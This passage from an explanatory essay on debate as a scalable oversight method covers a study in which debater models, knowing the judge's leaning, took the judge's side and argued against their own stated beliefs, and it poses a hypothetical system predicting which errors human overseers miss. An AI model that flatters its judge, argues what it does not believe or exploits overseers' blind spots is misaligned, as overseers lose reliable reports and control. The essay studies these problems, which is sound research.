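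Carro and colleagues studied debates on subjective questions in an earlier paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They first asked models for their own views so that they could compare the debates with those views. The title states one of the main findings. Yet when the models could choose a side and knew that the judge leaned the other way, they tended to take the judge's side. In direct comparisons of quality, arguments against a model's own view got higher ratings.

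An experimenter can measure how often a debater persuades the judge and whether it argues for its stated beliefs. If lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe, the second measurement is a way to study lying without an answer key. It is relevant to the 2018 proposal's claim that lies are harder to defend, because a procedure that favours sincere debaters gives them a reason to stay sincere.

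Neither measure can substitute for truth. A model can sincerely hold a foolish view, and its stated view may change with the wording of the question. The findings about persuasion and quality also point in opposite directions, so an experimenter's conclusions about which arguments were better would depend on which of the two was used in place of correctness. For the district's choice, a more modest test would be whether the debate left the official with accurate beliefs about costs and results, and able to explain what each side valued.

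### Can people judge such work at all?

All these methods assume that human judgment is good enough to build on, and researchers disagree about how much the methods can achieve on that basis. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a 90-minute August 2026 debate on scalable oversight between Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what people want, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

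Their opening disagreement was about the whole problem, not just how well people judge arguments, but it affects what a score can mean. If Yudkowsky is right, an official who catches 90% of the planted errors in today's plans may still be no use against a system that can predict which errors officials miss.

Irving's optimism doesn't depend on people being good judges in every setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which he co-wrote at the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out conditions for debate to give a model the right training signal. They include "good human input", a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough of what the model could do. He also told Tom Reed in a June 2026 podcast interview that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so even on his view, good scores with today's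 models may not last.

Experimenters can partly test the condition about human input. A debate on the tutoring plan should end in a small question, such as whether parents who sign their children up are likely to read with them more than other parents do. Specialists can answer many such questions confidently, even when they can't agree on the whole plan. Experimenters can collect these final questions and measure how often officials answer them correctly, which would show whether people give good input where debate relies on it.

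This only works for plans that can be judged by answering questions of that size. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. An official could answer every small question in a debate correctly and still have no good way to tell whether a veteran researcher is right that a project is worth five years of work.
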